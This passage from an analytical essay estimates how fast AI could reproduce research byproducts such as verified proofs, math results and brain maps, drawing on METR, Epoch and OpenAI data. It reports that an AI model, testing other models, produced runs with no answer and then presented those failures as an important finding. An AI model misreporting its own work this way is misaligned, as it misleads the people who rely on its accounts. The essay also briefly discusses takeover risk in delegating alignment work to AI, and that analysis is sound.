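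De Moura said the zlib proof "was not expected to be possible yet", so Dalrymple seems to have been right about proof writing, or even too cautious. The proof is weaker evidence about the award's other three jobs, because the AI had a detailed description of what to build in the original zlib code and its tests. An engineer who wants to model a power grid during a heatwave has no such description.

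Someone also has to choose which theorem to prove. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the equation above but be useless for compression. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications as well as proofs, but thinks people will still have to read the specifications and confirm that they match what was intended.

De Moura also argues that verification now needs better platforms more than better models. That supports ARIA's decision to spend on tools, though he leads the development of a platform himself. But in his other example, ten AI agents built a small verified programming language in one weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean, and he didn't write any of it. AI systems can build tools too, so part of ARIA's toolkit may face the same competition as the award that ARIA cancelled.

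ARIA has since made AI central to the work it funds. In its current cybersecurity call, it asks teams to use AI for proofs that would otherwise be too difficult. For projects like these, the baseline should include what other verification teams could do with the same models.

### Mathematics on request

The zlib proof is a single success, so it can't show how often AI systems fail. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 is more useful for estimating λ, because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says each of the 372 results solves an open problem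 or makes substantial progress on one, and that almost all came from one agent and one prompt.

The model therefore produced a result for about 9% of the problems. If AI companies made one such attempt a year at a typical open problem, λ would be about 0.1. Two attempts a year would make it 0.2, twice the top of the range suggested earlier for a small field. The calculation is rough because OpenAI chose the problems and some of the results are only partial. Problems that one model fails to solve are also likely to be harder than average for the next, although the next model will probably be better.

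OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Even if each failed attempt used as much, the total per success would be only about 32 hours.

A result fully replaces a program's theorem only if people can rely on it. OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of the results and planned to add more as it obtained them. It warned that results without such proofs may contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). An evaluator might date such a rival result from when someone finishes checking its proof.

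Someone had already posed each of these problems. If people would think of a particular question only once in 20 years on average, λ can't exceed 0.05, however good the models become. If λ is 0.02 for three years and then rises to 0.05 instead of 1, the £10 million-a-year byproduct adds £135 million instead of £36 million.

### When the rate might jump

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

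An evaluator can use this trend to guess when AI could reproduce a particular byproduct. The reviewer of MIRI's HOL paper thought one expert could finish the implementation in well under a year. If that means 1,000 hours, the horizon would have to double a little more than five times, which would take about 19 months, reaching 1,000 hours in mid-2028.

Errors in the time horizon would move that date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error that large equals only about four months of progress.

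The gap between tests and ordinary research may matter more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the horizon for real research doubled at METR's pace, models would need another 18 or 19 months to close that gap, which would put the HOL tool within reach in early 2030. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the forecasts, which suggests a later date.

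Other forecasters expect much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI systems will become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without the AI systems. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and it relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

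Three years is a reasonable middle guess, but an evaluator shouldn't use it alone. With a 30% chance of a jump after one year, 40% after three and 30% after ten, the expected added value is £46 million. That is more than the £36 million for a jump after exactly three years, because delaying the jump from three years to ten raises the added value by more than bringing it forward to one year lowers it.

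### Framing problems and doing laboratory work

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Much of the work in agent foundations is harder to check, because researchers have to decide what a good definition of rational belief would be.

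Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the standards for an acceptable result. In one task, which was to run an experiment on other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave those models so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

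In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. METR saw similar weaknesses, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

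Given these weaknesses, AI reduces the value of a theorem much more when the problem is already public than when nobody has framed it. If a problem is public and people would take ten years on average to solve it, solving it now is worth £77 million. That falls to £5 million if AI reduces the average to six months. If nobody has framed the problem, and somebody else would need 20 years on average to do so before work on solving it could begin, the same improvement in AI reduces the added value only from £173 million to £128 million.

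Logical induction is closer to the second kind. The general problem was old, but Garrabrant and colleagues had to decide what it would mean for a reasoner to handle it well. Once they had written down their criterion, proving that an algorithm could meet it became the sort of task a model can attempt from a single prompt. MIRI's most lasting contribution may therefore be the criterion itself. FairBot is a less clear case, because economists had already asked how programs could cooperate after reading each other's code.

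The advantage of framing problems may not last. Epoch no longer tests whether models can make a basic chart, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 usually does so acceptably on the first try. Hong and colleagues found that models could already suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

By Payne's estimate, proofreading is most of the cost of an electron-microscope brain map, so better AI could make these maps much cheaper and raise λ for all of them. But somebody would still have to obtain the animals, prepare the tissue and run the microscopes for months. Cheaper proofreading would attract many more rivals to a mouse map, while a naked mole-rat map would still need a funder who wanted one.

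### The same discount for alignment research

If AI lowers the additional value of a byproduct, it may do the same to alignment research itself. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes this argument in response to people who say that research on s-risks (futures with suffering on an enormous scale) can wait, because aligned AI systems could do it later and, without alignment, there would be little hope of influencing the future anyway. The essay replies that OpenAI's alignment team, and to some extent Anthropic, also plans to give much of the alignment work to AI.

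The argument depends on two assumptions that the essay considers plausible. The first is that companies would align models on tasks that people can evaluate, because they want useful products. The second is that models that only make predictions could then help with harder alignment problems without much risk of taking over. If both assumptions hold, AI will make much of today's alignment research obsolete. One reader said they already discounted alignment research for this reason. Someone who rejects either assumption can consistently discount alignment research less than work on a proof library, since AI may be able to write the library safely but not solve alignment safely.

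The essay also gives reasons for people to do some of the work now. They need practice to recognise good research and to provide examples for training AI. Their attempts may reveal that alignment is harder than expected, in time to argue against deploying a dangerous system. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, early mistakes could persist in all later generations. According to the essay, these reasons apply to s-risk research too. It concludes that people exaggerate the difference between the two fields, although alignment research probably still has the better chance of changing the outcome.

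Early work can also influence the byproducts that AI systems produce. De Moura calls Mathlib the dataset that every AI system for mathematics trains on, and Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train future models with ARIA's tools. A program that produces such material can claim part of the credit for what the models later do. An AI system therefore isn't always an independent source of the same results. If a model trained on MIRI's papers proves a similar theorem, that doesn't show what it would have done without them.

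For a recent byproduct, an evaluator could test a model whose training data ended before the byproduct was released. She would give the model the tools and papers available at the time and see whether it produced an equivalent. She would have to word the request carefully, because a precise question may reveal the idea that made the byproduct new.

Another reason to do alignment research before AI can do it is that a lead of a few months can be valuable when an important decision is close. Suppose a safety method would be worth £100 million a year for the next six months, while companies are training their first fully automated researchers. Even if λ is 1, having the method now adds £39 million over those six months. With the same λ, software worth a steady £10 million a year adds only £9.7 million over its whole future.

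Few byproducts have such a deadline. A drug company can use a brain map in either 2027 or 2028, and a theorem about contracts is unlikely to be ten times as useful to economists in any particular half-year. The urgency that protects alignment research from the discount applies mostly to a program's main goal, so a supporter can't use it to defend the value of the byproducts.
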